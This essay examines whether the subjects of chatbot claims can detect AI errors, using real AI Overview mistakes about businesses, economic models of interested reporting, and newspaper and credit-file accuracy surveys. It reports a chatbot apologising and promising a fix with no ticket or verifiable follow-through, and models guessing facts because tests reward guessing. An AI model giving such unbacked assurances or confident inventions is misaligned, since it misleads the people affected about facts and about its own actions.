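# Using the subjects of AI claims to detect errors

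## What it means to have subjects check AI claims

Chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes make false statements about real people, businesses and written works. The *subject* of a statement is the person or business it is about, or whose work it describes, and the subject can often tell at once when it is wrong. A *subject check* is the subject's judgement on whether the statement is true, with any correction the subject offers. Newspapers have long taken corrections from the people in their stories. Whether AI developers could routinely do the same depends on how many false statements subjects would catch and how reliable their reports would be.

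### One false answer, five steps

In an invented example, Rosa Marchetti owns a small restaurant, the Blue Heron. Someone planning a dinner asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot answers that Daniel Price owns the restaurant and that the city fined it $2,500 last year for hygiene violations. Both statements are false. Five things have to happen before Marchetti's knowledge helps anyone.

First, she has to see the answer. It appeared on somebody else's screen and nobody notified her, so she will probably hear about it from a customer, if at all. This happened to two real businesses in the summer of 2026. Amanda Herrfort, who owns a bakery and restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, could not understand why customers kept asking whether she was closing until someone sent her a screenshot of a Google AI summary with a closing date of July 31, CTV News reported. At the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby,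 Ohio, sales dropped for weeks before a customer told co-owner Chanel Bush that Google's summary listed the shop as permanently closed, according to News 5 Cleveland.

Second, she has to judge the claim. People know a lot about themselves, but they sometimes misremember. Marchetti can judge the owner's name without thinking. The fine takes a little more thought, since she may have half forgotten an inspector's warning, or the city may have fined the previous tenant at the same address.

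Third, she has to find somewhere to report it. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, invites feedback on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. OpenAI's page on the *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form for people protected by certain privacy laws. Herrfort typed her complaint into Google's chatbot, which replied with an apology and a promise to fix the problem. The summary later changed, but nobody outside Google can tell whether her message was the reason. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) pointed out that such a promise comes with no ticket number and no appeal.

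Fourth, an *adjudicator* has to decide whether the reported error is real. This might be an editor, the AI company, a regulator, a court or another AI. Marchetti's word alone should not settle the matter, because a restaurant that had paid a fine would also have reason to send the same message. The business register can confirm who owns the Blue Heron. The city's inspection records can probably show whether there was a fine, if the city publishes them.

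Fifth, someone has to repair the system so that the next person who asks gets a correct answer. Developers can do this in several ways, from correcting a source document to altering the model, but none is certain to last. *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* (Weitzenkamp, 2026) describes how Bush argued with Google's chatbot for weeks. Its answer became correct and then wrong again, and at one point its answer was that the shop had never existed.

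### Why anyone would want subjects as checkers

Subject checks are appealing largely because subjects know things that nobody else does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) describes asking an open-source model for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai could recognize the errors immediately, while a hired fact-checker would have had to look for a birth record, and for most people would not have found one online.

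Subjects also check claims without pay from the developer, because a falsehood about them usually harms them. Bush lost sales and told Weitzenkamp that the dispute "was consuming my life".

The number of subjects available to check claims also grows with the number of claims, whereas a company's team of hired fact-checkers stays the same size however many answers its chatbot gives. If a chatbot starts answering questions about every restaurant in Ohio, the owner of each one can, in principle, check the claims about it. The match between claims and available checkers is rough, since a film star is the subject of far more claims than she could ever read, but it is best for obscure subjects, where outside checkers are weakest.

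The motive that leads subjects to check claims without pay also biases what they report. Marchetti would complain about a false claim that she had been fined, but might well keep quiet about a false claim that she had won an award.

### How false statements about a named subject arise

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text. This works well for patterns, such as spelling, but badly for arbitrary facts. OpenAI's plain-language account of the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares predicting such facts to guessing a pet's birthday from its photograph, where skill doesn't help because the photograph contains no clue. The Blue Heron's ownership is this kind of fact. If it appears only once or twice in the training text, the model may not retain it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a model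 can often score better in training by predicting a common, generic continuation than by predicting the rare true one. The model then gives a plausible name instead of the real owner's.

Kalai and colleagues argue that after only this first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If one birthday in five appears only once, the model should invent an answer for at least one birthday in five. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point that it could not earn by admitting ignorance.

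Models decline some questions about people, and how they do so helps to show which people they are most likely to invent claims about. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in one of its Claude models that makes the model decline by default for lack of information. When the model recognises a name, other internal signals switch this default off. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had found similar recognition signals in other models. If the model recognises the name but has no other information about the person, the refusal still switches off and the model makes something up. This suggests that models are more likely to invent claims about slightly known people, such as a restaurateur with a handful of reviews or an academic with a few well-read papers, than about celebrities or complete unknowns.

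Shared names can also cause errors, even when the individual facts are true. An Illinois bakery with the same name as Herrfort's really was closing. The musician Ashley MacIsaac learned that a Google summary had confused him with another man with the same last name only after his hosts cancelled a concert (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes how a model can combine correct facts about several people with the same name into a false biography. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) showed that the models of the time often merged people in this way even when given the separate documents. These errors are hard for an adjudicator to judge, because a search for the disputed statement may turn up a genuine source.

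Sources can also be stale or bad. A model's training text stops at some date, so if Marchetti bought the Blue Heron after that date, the model may still name the seller as the owner. Many systems now use *retrieval*, which means looking up documents when a question comes in and answering from them. Retrieval helps with staleness, but errors in the documents can end up in the answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites an AI Overview that presented an April Fool's joke about bees powering computers as fact. ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes a Texas company, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, whose website listed more than 850 employees and an industry award. The company legally exists, but the site's contents appear to be fictional, and Google's AI Overview repeated the award as fact. Suspicious reporters had to catch the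 error, because a company gains nothing by objecting to a summary that credits it with a prize.

The subject usually cannot tell which of these things went wrong. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that the output alone does not show whether a model memorised a record, combined scattered clues or fell back on what is true of people in general. So Marchetti can tell the developer that Daniel Price does not own her restaurant, but she cannot explain how the model came up with his name, and the right repair depends on that.

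### Private people, businesses and authors

A private person knows things about herself that no register records, such as where she works now, whether she has children, or whether she has a particular illness. She can prove little of this, and doing so often means revealing more personal information than a false AI claim about her did. OpenAI's removal form covers information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, so someone may use it to ask for a true statement to be removed. A developer would therefore be wrong to count every request as an error report. Some questions about a person also have more than one right answer, since people hold two jobs or move house.

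Businesses are easier to check because registers record who owns them, licences and inspection reports are often public, and anyone can phone to ask whether the shop is open. Their motives are also fairly predictable, since they want customers. They will immediately dispute a false claim that they have closed, and may also dispute a true claim that they were fined over hygiene. But AI can still get a well-documented business wrong. Bush controlled her shop's official Google listing throughout, and the AI summary above it still showed the shop as closed.

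Cited authors are in an unusual position because their own work is the evidence. If a chatbot credits a paper with a finding it does not contain, the author can point to the page, and an adjudicator can read it without having to trust her. She mostly wants credit and a fair account, so she may be slow to object when an answer overstates the importance of her results. She may also dispute a summary that is fair but unwelcome, and the text will not always settle that dispute.

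Authors also can't catch every kind of false reference. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) separates references that a model invents outright from references to real papers with the details wrong. A real paper's author can complain about the wrong details, but an invented paper has no author to complain unless it is attributed to a real researcher who happens to come across it.

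### Claims with no usable subject

Much of what chatbots produce is about nobody in particular, so no subject can confirm it. Examples include the boiling point of acetone and the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous. The dead cannot object, and the heirs and biographers who sometimes object for them lack the first-hand knowledge that made the subject worth asking. Groups without a spokesman, such as left-handed people or the residents of Leeds, have no one who can answer for all their members.

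Some sentences mix claims that a subject can check with claims that it can't. A drug company can check whether an answer names the right manufacturer for a pill. Whether the pill works is a question about nature, on which the company has data and a stake in the answer but not the direct knowledge it has of its own products. Opinions raise a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues give the example "Anna's father was a good cook", which contains a relationship that can be checked and a judgment that can't. So a low error rate in statements about restaurants would be poor evidence about the same chatbot's medical answers.

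### Public pages and private answers

Most older arrangements for corrections developed for public pages. A newspaper article or an encyclopedia entry has one current version that anyone can inspect. Its subject can find it, send an editor the link, and check later whether the editor changed it.

A chatbot's answer has none of these properties. It appears to one user, may differ for the next, and usually leaves nothing for an outsider to examine once the conversation closes. Slightly rewording a question can change the answer, and Google advises users on its help page to ask several versions. AI Overviews are a little more public, since anyone can type the same search, but they change too. Each time Bush asked the chatbot for its source, it named a different one.

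Suppose the false fine appears in one answer out of twenty, and that the answers are independent. If 10,000 people ask about the Blue Heron, about 500 of them will read that the city fined it. Marchetti has a 5% chance of seeing the claim if she asks once, and about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) if she asks five times, so she could easily conclude that her customer was confused. Five clean answers after a repair wouldn't show that it had worked either, because she would get them about 77% of the time even if nobody had changed anything.

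A correction also doesn't reach the people who read the original claim. A newspaper can print a notice where its readers will look, but the 500 people who read the AI's claim about the fine get no such notice, and they have already eaten somewhere else.

### Exposure, precision, recall and one-sided reporting

*Exposure* is the chance that a subject sees a given statement about them. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real, and *recall* is the share of real errors that get reported.

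Suppose a chatbot produces 200 false statements about one city's restaurants, of which 120 hurt the restaurant and 80 flatter it. Exposure is 25%, so owners see 50 of these statements, 30 hurtful and 20 flattering. They report 24 of the hurtful ones and one of the flattering ones. They also report five true statements, including a couple about genuine fines. The developer receives 30 reports, of which 25 are right, so precision is 83%. Recall is 25 out of 200, or 12.5%, so most of the errors go unreported even though the reports are mostly reliable.

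A developer can estimate precision by investigating a sample of the reports. Recall is much harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the unreported errors. Someone would have to independently check a sample of all the chatbot's statements. The developer was hoping to avoid that work, but a small sample now and then might be enough.

The example shows *one-sided reporting*, the tendency of subjects to report errors that hurt them and stay silent about errors that flatter them. Recall is 20% for the hurtful falsehoods and about 1% for the flattering ones. If the developer repairs every confirmed error, 96 hurtful and 79 flattering falsehoods remain. With further rounds of reporting, the chatbot would make fewer errors, but a growing share of them would favour the restaurants. Economists have formally studied how much a listener can learn from someone with a stake in the answer, and their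 results bear on how an adjudicator should interpret both Marchetti's complaints and her silence.

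## Theory: how much an interested party's report can reveal

Suppose Rosa Marchetti writes to the chatbot's developer, without attaching evidence, that the city never fined the Blue Heron. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* because it costs nothing to send and the recipient can't check it. Three economic models help show what the developer could still learn from her. The first deals with what she says, the second with what she can prove, and the third with who would look for the evidence.

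### A complaint with no evidence

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. In the standard version, both want a higher action when the number is higher, but the sender always wants it somewhat higher than the receiver does. Each knows what the other wants, and the receiver draws sensible conclusions from the message.

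For example, a customer might ask the chatbot what share of the Blue Heron's ingredients comes from local farms. The developer wants the chatbot to give the true figure. Marchetti wants it to give one 10 percentage points higher, because a slight exaggeration brings in customers but a large one would annoy them once they read the menu. The developer can't check the figure, and before hearing from Marchetti it considers every figure from 0% to 100% equally likely.

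Complete honesty doesn't last in this situation. If the developer printed whatever she reported, she would add 10 points. If the developer expected this and subtracted 10, she would add 20. A 2025 lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a presidential adviser who likes military intervention. He won't admit this, and will tell the president that the conflict is very serious.

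A vaguer message can work, though. Suppose Marchetti can only say that the share is "low", meaning under 30%, or "high", and that the developer prints the middle of the range, 15% or 65%. If her true figure is 25%, she wants the chatbot to print 35%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so she truthfully says "low". If her true figure is 35%, she wants 45%, which is closer to 65%, so she truthfully says "high". At exactly 30%, she wants 40%, which is halfway between the two printed figures. She never gains by lying, so the developer learns whether the share is under 30%.

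Crawford and Sobel proved that under their assumptions honest communication always takes this form, with the sender revealing only the range in which the number lies. In their *Corrigendum*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, so the theorem stands. The closer the two parties' interests, the finer the ranges can be. If Marchetti wanted only 2 extra points, she could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If she wanted 25 or more, she could not credibly distinguish any, and the developer would do best to ignore her.

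Disputes over AI claims are often worse than this, because there is no middle position. Marchetti wants the claim about the fine deleted whether or not it is true. According to slides from another MIT OpenCourseWare course, no message can carry information when the sender always wants the same action. If a complaint alone were enough to get a claim deleted, every owner with a fine to hide would complain, and the developer would learn nothing from complaints.

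Real people don't always lie when it would benefit them. Some dislike lying, some are afraid of getting caught, and many can't be bothered. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) showed that messages can carry more information when lying has a downside for the sender. A developer could discourage lying by requiring a signed statement, or by giving less weight to later complaints from someone it has caught lying. Disputes help detect errors to the extent that subjects dispute false claims more readily than true ones. If they disputed both equally often, the developer could learn just as much by picking claims at random.

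### Evidence that a subject can show or withhold

Marchetti's position improves if she can get a letter from the city confirming that it never fined her. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied whether competition leads people who can withhold evidence but can't fake it to reveal all the relevant information, as lawyers and lobbyists often assume.

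They found that a sufficiently sceptical and well-informed listener may not need any competition. Suppose every restaurant in the city has an inspection certificate with a score out of 100. The developer knows this, and knows that owners want to look clean. It announces that it will assume the worst about any owner who doesn't show a certificate. An owner with a score of 98 shows hers. An owner with 90 then has to show hers too, or the developer will assume her score is lower. The same reasoning applies to every owner except those with the lowest possible score, who gain nothing by showing it. The developer therefore learns every score without sending out an inspector.

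A naive listener does much worse. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes Milgrom and Roberts's unsophisticated decision-maker as one who becomes informed only by receiving the information. An owner with a score of 62 can keep quiet, and a naive developer will go on believing what it believed before. A rival with access to the same certificate can make up for the naivety. The rival gains by producing the certificate if the developer's impression of the restaurant is too favourable, and the owner gains by producing it if the impression is too harsh.

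This works only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two hotels on the same beach compete for guests, yet both would keep quiet about a false claim that the beach is the cleanest in the country. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition isn't generally enough to protect a naive or poorly informed listener. The listener needs both competition and scepticism, unless the parties' interests are strongly opposed or the listener is trying to help the parties themselves.

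Scepticism about silence is hard to justify for AI claims. Marchetti may never have seen the claim about the fine, or may have no evidence against it, since the city may not write letters about fines that it never imposed. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* adds a cost of reporting to a model of this kind and finds that informed parties typically never reveal everything. Even an owner with good evidence might decide that a correction isn't worth an afternoon of filling in forms, so a developer that took her silence as an admission that the claim was true would often be wrong.

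Applying scepticism to flattering claims would be easier. A developer could have its chatbot mention an award only when a source independent of the subject confirms it. A subject who wanted the mention would then have to supply the proof. This rule would probably have kept Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals' award out of Google's summary. It would also leave out some genuine awards, particularly those of small businesses whose owners never hear about the rule.

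### Why two partisans may find more than one neutral investigator

So far, we have assumed that the subject or a rival already has the evidence. Often somebody has to look for it, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how a decision-maker can get people to do that. Courts rely on partisans to find evidence. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to look for evidence that helps the prosecution, and it isn't obvious why a system meant to find the truth should work that way.

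In their model, a decision-maker can move in either of two opposite directions or leave things as they are. There may be evidence for each direction, and an investigator has to make an effort to find it, which the decision-maker can't observe. The crucial assumption is that the decision-maker can tie the investigator's pay to the final decision but not to the evidence, because it's easier to specify a decision in a contract than to specify what counts as good evidence. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, it cancels out and the decision-maker leaves things as they are. The investigator then gets the same pay as one who found nothing.

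Suppose the developer suspects that the chatbot's description of the Blue Heron is too kind or too harsh. It hires one fact-checker and pays her a bonus if the description changes. She can search for evidence that it is too kind, evidence that it is too harsh, or both, and each search has a 60% chance of success. If she does only one search, she has a 60% chance of the bonus. If she does both, she gets the bonus only when exactly one succeeds, a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The second search lowers her chances, so no bonus is large enough to make her do it. Paying her when nothing changes doesn't help, because she could then earn the money without searching.

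Now suppose the developer hires one person to argue that the description is too kind and another to argue that it is too harsh, and pays each only when the decision favors her side. Each wins when her own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If a search takes effort worth $60, a bonus of $250 just covers it, since 24% of $250 is $60. Both have a reason to search, and the developer pays $120 on average for a full investigation.

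This argument for partisans is weaker if the developer can pay for evidence directly. A company that could reward a fact-checker for each document she found would need only one fact-checker. Partisans also have a reason to hide evidence. Someone looking for evidence against the Blue Heron may discover that its award is genuine, and will probably not mention it.

Beniers and colleagues extended the model to let evidence arrive at different times. They found that having one side search first and the other second can cost less, because the decision-maker can set the second side's reward based on what the first has found. The drawback is a slower decision or a less thorough search. Complaints about AI claims would naturally follow this order, with the subject objecting first and someone else replying.

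The developer wouldn't have to pay Marchetti to take part. She would go through her old inspection letters because she cares about the answer. But there may be nobody with a similar stake looking for evidence on the other side.

### Rivals as a counterweight

A developer that accepted reports from rivals as well as subjects could catch some of the flattering errors that subjects don't report. If a chatbot wrongly says that the Blue Heron won a "best restaurant" award, the restaurant that did win has a strong reason to object and can prove its case by pointing to the list of winners.

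But rivals know less than subjects do. The restaurant across the street can look up an award but doesn't know whether Marchetti trained in Lyon. Rivals are also biased in the opposite direction from the subject, so they may dispute true praise and leave a false accusation in place. Adding more interested parties doesn't always help, either. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds that a decision-maker can sometimes do better by barring one party from reporting.

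The larger problem is that most private people have no rival. If a chatbot credits a nurse with a degree she never earned, nobody in particular loses by it. She might face an opponent in a custody dispute, an election or a competition for a job, but for most of her life no one has a reason to check a chatbot's claims about her qualifications.

Authors fall somewhere in between. A chatbot that credits a discovery to the wrong researcher usually takes credit from another, who can point to an earlier paper. If it exaggerates a paper's importance, nobody else loses enough to complain. Rivals are therefore most useful for detecting errors that benefit one subject and harm someone identifiable.

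### A worked example with 1,000 claims

This example uses invented numbers to show how these motives affect the results. A chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the subjects see every claim. They report half of the false claims that hurt them and one in twenty of those that flatter them. They also dispute one in ten of the true claims that are unflattering.

| Kind of claim | Number of claims | Share that subjects dispute | Complaints |
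|---|---|---|---|
| False and unflattering | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| False and flattering | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| True and unflattering | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| True and flattering or neutral | 700 | 0% | 0 |

The developer receives 52 complaints, of which 32 identify real errors and 20 are false. Precision is 62% and recall is 32%. Subjects are fairly honest in this example, since they complain about only 10% of the unflattering truths. But unflattering truths outnumber unflattering falsehoods by more than three to one, so even this low rate produces many false complaints.

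If the developer accepts every complaint, it deletes 32 errors and 20 true claims. The share of false claims falls from 10% to about 7%, but the chatbot also becomes more flattering. Of the 68 remaining errors, 38 (56%) flatter their subjects, up from 40%.

The complaints are still informative. Before anyone complains, an unflattering claim has a 23% chance of being false (60 out of 260). A complaint raises this to 60%, and silence lowers it to 14%. For flattering and neutral claims, silence lowers the chance only from 5.4% to 5.1%. But the adjudicator has good reason to believe a subject who objects to a flattering claim, and in this example both such complaints are right.

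An adjudicator considerably reduces the damage from false complaints. Suppose it accepts 90% of the valid complaints and 20% of the false ones. It then accepts about 29 valid complaints and 4 false ones, so precision among accepted complaints rises to about 88%, and the number of truths the chatbot loses falls from 20 to 4. Recall falls slightly, to 29%. The adjudicator hardly affects the bias, because it can only rule on complaints that somebody sends, and 54% of the remaining errors are still flattering.

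Low exposure does much more damage to recall. If subjects see only one claim in ten, they report about three real errors, and recall falls to 3.2%. Precision stays at 62%, because false complaints fall by the same proportion. A developer that judged the system by the quality of the complaints it received wouldn't notice the drop in recall.

Precision can also fall because the chatbot has improved. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, split between flattering and unflattering in the same proportions as before, and subjects behave as they did. They now send about 6 valid complaints and 22 false ones, so precision drops to about 23% because there are fewer errors to find. The developer might wrongly conclude that subjects had become less honest.

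Suppose that, in the original example, a quarter of the flattering or neutral claims concern a business with an attentive rival. That covers 10 of the 40 flattering errors and 175 of the 700 flattering or neutral true claims. If rivals report half of these errors and dispute a tenth of these true claims, they add about 5 valid complaints and 18 false ones. Recall rises from 32% to about 37%, while precision falls from 62% to about 50%. The developer hears about more than three times as many flattering errors as before, but it needs an adjudicator even more.

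### Estimating the errors that nobody reports

In practice the developer wouldn't know there were 100 errors, so it couldn't calculate recall. It could estimate the total by comparing two independent checks.

Auditors can estimate the share of all errors that subjects report by using a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If 40% of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake. To apply this to errors, auditors search for them without seeing the subjects' reports. The share of the auditors' errors that subjects also reported estimates the share of all errors that subjects reported. The estimated total number of errors is the number subjects found times the number auditors found, divided by the number both found.

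Suppose there are 100 errors. Subjects find 32, auditors find 40, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is 32 × 40 ÷ 16, or 80. The two checks together have found 56 different errors, so the developer would think 24 remained undiscovered when 44 did. The developer would also estimate the subjects' recall at 40%, when it is 32%.

The estimate is too low because the checks weren't independent. If they had been, they would have found about 13 errors in common. They found 16 because some errors are easy for both subjects and auditors to find, such as the wrong owner of a restaurant in a public register, while others are hard for both. The method gives a low estimate of the remaining errors when the overlap is large, even if it is large only because both checks found the same easy errors.

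The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the auditors look only for undeserved praise and find 20 of the 40 flattering errors. Subjects reported only two flattering errors, so the lists would probably have one error in common, and the estimate would be 32 × 20 ÷ 1, or 640. Estimating flattering errors separately fixes this, since 2 × 20 ÷ 1 gives the correct figure of 40. But that figure depends on a single shared error, and if the lists had happened to share two, the estimate would have been 20.

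The estimate is more reliable if the auditors choose claims at random. If they check 400 of the 1,000 claims and recognise every error, they should find about 40 errors, of which subjects will have reported about 13. The estimated total is then close to 100. The developer could get the same total by scaling up the 40 errors in 400 claims, but comparing the sample with the complaints also shows which kinds of error subjects miss.

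Auditors won't recognise every error, however. Some claims, like the one about Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, are easy for the subject to check and almost impossible for anyone else. If such a claim is wrong and the subject never sees it, the error will be missing from both lists.

### The assumptions that matter most

The results in this example depend most on how often subjects dispute true claims. If they disputed half of the unflattering true claims, the same share as for unflattering false ones, they would send 100 false complaints and precision would fall from 62% to 24%. An adjudicator could remove many of these false complaints, but only where someone could produce evidence. It therefore matters how often subjects can prove a claim false and how well adjudicators tell valid complaints from false ones.

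Exposure matters most for recall, and a developer can raise it by showing subjects what its chatbot says about them. That would help only if people then read the claims, noticed the mistakes and reported them. The assumption that they report 50% of harmful errors may be far too high, and the 5% figure for flattering errors is a guess, as people have little reason to admit such errors. The closest evidence on these rates comes from studies that asked people to check news stories, credit files and medical notes about themselves.

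## Surveys: subjects checking news stories, credit files and medical notes

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis daily papers, mailed them to people named in the stories and asked what was wrong. These people checked 591 of the stories and found errors in 46%. Researchers have copied his method ever since, so newspapers have the longest record of what subjects notice when shown a text.

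### What people find in stories about themselves

Eight American surveys of this kind between 1936 and 2005 found errors in 41% to 61% of stories, according to a table that the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces in a review of the research. The largest was *Accuracy Matters* (2005), by Scott Maier, a former reporter who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon. He took 4,800 local stories from 14 US papers and wrote to one main source for each, someone in the story with first-hand knowledge of the events. About 68% replied, and they found at least one error in 61% of the stories.

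That figure mixes two kinds of complaint. Maier counted a wrong name, date, number or quotation as an objective error, and 48% of stories had at least one. He counted a complaint as subjective if the source accepted the facts but thought the story misleading. Sources said that 28% of stories left out something essential and 18% were sensationalised. Objective errors are much easier for an adjudicator to settle, although some are still hard. The most common was misquotation, in 21% of stories, and without a recording the adjudicator often has only the source's memory and the reporter's notes to compare.

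Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey with five regional papers in each country. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories and Italian sources in 52%. Half of the Swiss sources replied but only 15% of the Italians, so the Italian figure is weak evidence. Swiss sources may have reported more errors than American sources because they checked more strictly, not because their papers were less accurate. They also trusted their papers more and rated the errors as less serious. This kind of survey can't separate the accuracy of a story from the strictness of the person checking it.

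Other findings also suggest that the results depend on who checks the story. In a survey of two West Coast papers around 1968, William Blankenburg found that sources were less critical of stories by reporters they knew personally, though reporters may also make fewer mistakes about people they know. In 1982, William Tillinghast showed reporters the complaints that sources had made about their stories. The reporters, particularly the younger ones, often insisted that the story was right, and he concluded that much of what people call error is a difference of opinion. Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy In Journalism*, adds that people who appear in the news don't always care most about accuracy. Palmer found in interviews that they cared more about simply being in the news and about how the story came to be published.

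Sources also seldom blamed themselves. When Maier asked why an error had occurred, American sources blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in 26% of stories and wrong information from the source in 0.9%. Yet a German study that Porlezza and colleagues cite traced most of the factual errors in news agency reports to the press releases behind them. The two studies covered different kinds of story, but 0.9% still looks too low, and subjects who supplied a false fact have little reason to report it.

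One way around these problems is to check stories against official records instead of asking people. Kocher and Shaw proposed this in 1979, but most of what a story contains has no official record. Researchers in Ireland took a similar approach in 2009. They fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%). This is close to the error rate that sources usually report, so it is less likely that sources invent most of their complaints. The similar rates don't show that the two methods would find the same errors.

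### What people report when nobody asks

In a follow-up study, Maier examined how often newspapers corrected their errors. He used 3,600 stories from ten newspapers, and Slate reported that about 69% of the sources completed the survey. This time he counted only objective errors and assumed that the sources were right about them. The sources identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories they checked. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those 1,220 stories.

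Only about 11% of the sources who found an error had told the paper, so the papers didn't know about most of the errors. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that the others' reasons for not speaking up included thinking the error too small to bother with, doubting that a correction would do much good, and fearing that the paper would retaliate. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title.

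Telling the paper about an error hardly helped. Papers corrected four (3%) of the 130 stories whose sources said they had done so. If those four are among the 23 corrected stories, the papers corrected 19 of the other 1,090, or just under 2%. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Nobody investigated the other 126 complaints, so the 3% doesn't measure how many were justified. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) lists Maier's guesses about why the figure is so low: some sources may not have known whom to contact, and some reporters may have ignored complaints because a published correction is embarrassing. Some sources were presumably also wrong.

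Sources can be confidently wrong even about their own work. In *Mistaken Nation*, Paul Farhi (2012), a reporter at the Washington Post, describes how the economist Clyde Prestowitz told him that the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria had used a quotation from Prestowitz's book without crediting it. Farhi found the credit in one edition of Zakaria's book, but Prestowitz said the publisher had added it only after he complained. The Post ran the story without checking the earlier editions, which were publicly available. It retracted the story the next day because every edition had credited Prestowitz.

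The number of corrections depends heavily on how easy it is to complain. The New York Times, which prints a phone number and an email address for reporting errors, published about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist attributed the increase to these invitations, not to worse reporting. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. Both organisations may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of inviting complaints, but a sudden fall in accuracy is an unlikely explanation. Judging a publication or a chatbot by how many corrections it issues may therefore penalise one that invites complaints and acts on them.

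### Credit files

A credit file is a record of someone's loans, payments and debts, which lenders use to decide whether to lend to them and at what interest rate. An error can cost that person money, and US law lets them dispute it. The credit reporting agency generally has 30 days to investigate. It passes the complaint to the lender or other organisation that supplied the information, and it must delete anything it finds to be inaccurate or can't verify.

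The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, studied how often people would find errors in their credit files if they looked. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress* (2012), staff drew names at random from the databases of the three national credit reporting agencies and sent 28,549 invitations, offering $25 or $75 for taking part. They wrote to more people with low credit scores, who were less likely to reply. The response rate was 3.9%, and 1,001 people gave usable answers.

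Each participant reviewed about three credit files by phone with a trained associate, for a total of 2,968 files. The associate explained confusing entries, such as an account listed under an unfamiliar company name, and this resolved some apparent errors. If the participant still believed that an entry was wrong, and the error was of a kind that could affect a credit score, the associate wrote a dispute letter. The participant had only to sign it, add identifying details and post it. The researchers kept a copy of the original file, waited at least eight weeks and obtained a new one. Analysts at FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, then calculated how much the credit agency's changes had altered the person's score.

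Of the 1,001 participants:

- 262 (26%) disputed at least one error that might have affected their score.
- 206 (21%) had at least one file changed after the dispute.
- 129 (13%) had a change in their score.
- 52 (5%) moved into a better risk category, which could get them a cheaper car loan.

The agencies made a change for 79% of the people who disputed something. The rate was lower for individual entries: they changed 395 of 708 disputed account entries and 267 of 502 disputed debt collection entries, or 55% of the two combined. The rates differ partly because 109 participants had some of their disputed entries changed and others left alone.

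Neither percentage exactly measures the share of disputes that were correct, because an agency deletes a true entry if the lender can't confirm it and keeps a false one if the lender insists. The FTC therefore went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. According to the FTC's 2015 announcement, 37 of them (31%) now accepted that the original information was correct. They had been wrong even though they had gone through their files with expert help and had no obvious reason to lie to the researchers. The other 84 still believed that something in their file was inaccurate, but half of them planned to give up disputing it.

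Precision may be lower outside a study. In 2003 the credit reporting industry's trade association estimated that between 10.5% and 54% of the roughly four million disputes a year concerned real errors. The industry had an interest in a low number, but ordinary disputants have no associate to talk them out of a mistaken complaint, and some may dispute debts they know they owe.

The FTC could not estimate how many errors made people look more creditworthy than they were, because participants mostly disputed negative entries. The associates had warned them that a dispute could raise or lower their score, but 195 of the 211 scores that changed went up. The restaurant examples assumed this kind of one-sided reporting, but the study did not measure how common it was, because nobody checked the files for undeserved good marks.

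### How many of the errors people notice do they dispute?

The newspaper figure of 11% comes from people who mostly had little to gain. People had more at stake in a 2011 study of credit files, which the trade association paid the Policy & Economic Research Council, a consulting group, to carry out. Participants noticed possible errors in 19.2% of the files they examined, disputed something in 12.7%, and said they intended to in another 2.8%. About two-thirds of the files with a noticed error led to a dispute. That is six times the newspaper rate, but participants had a guidebook, reminders and extra payments to encourage them, and they still left a third of these files undisputed.

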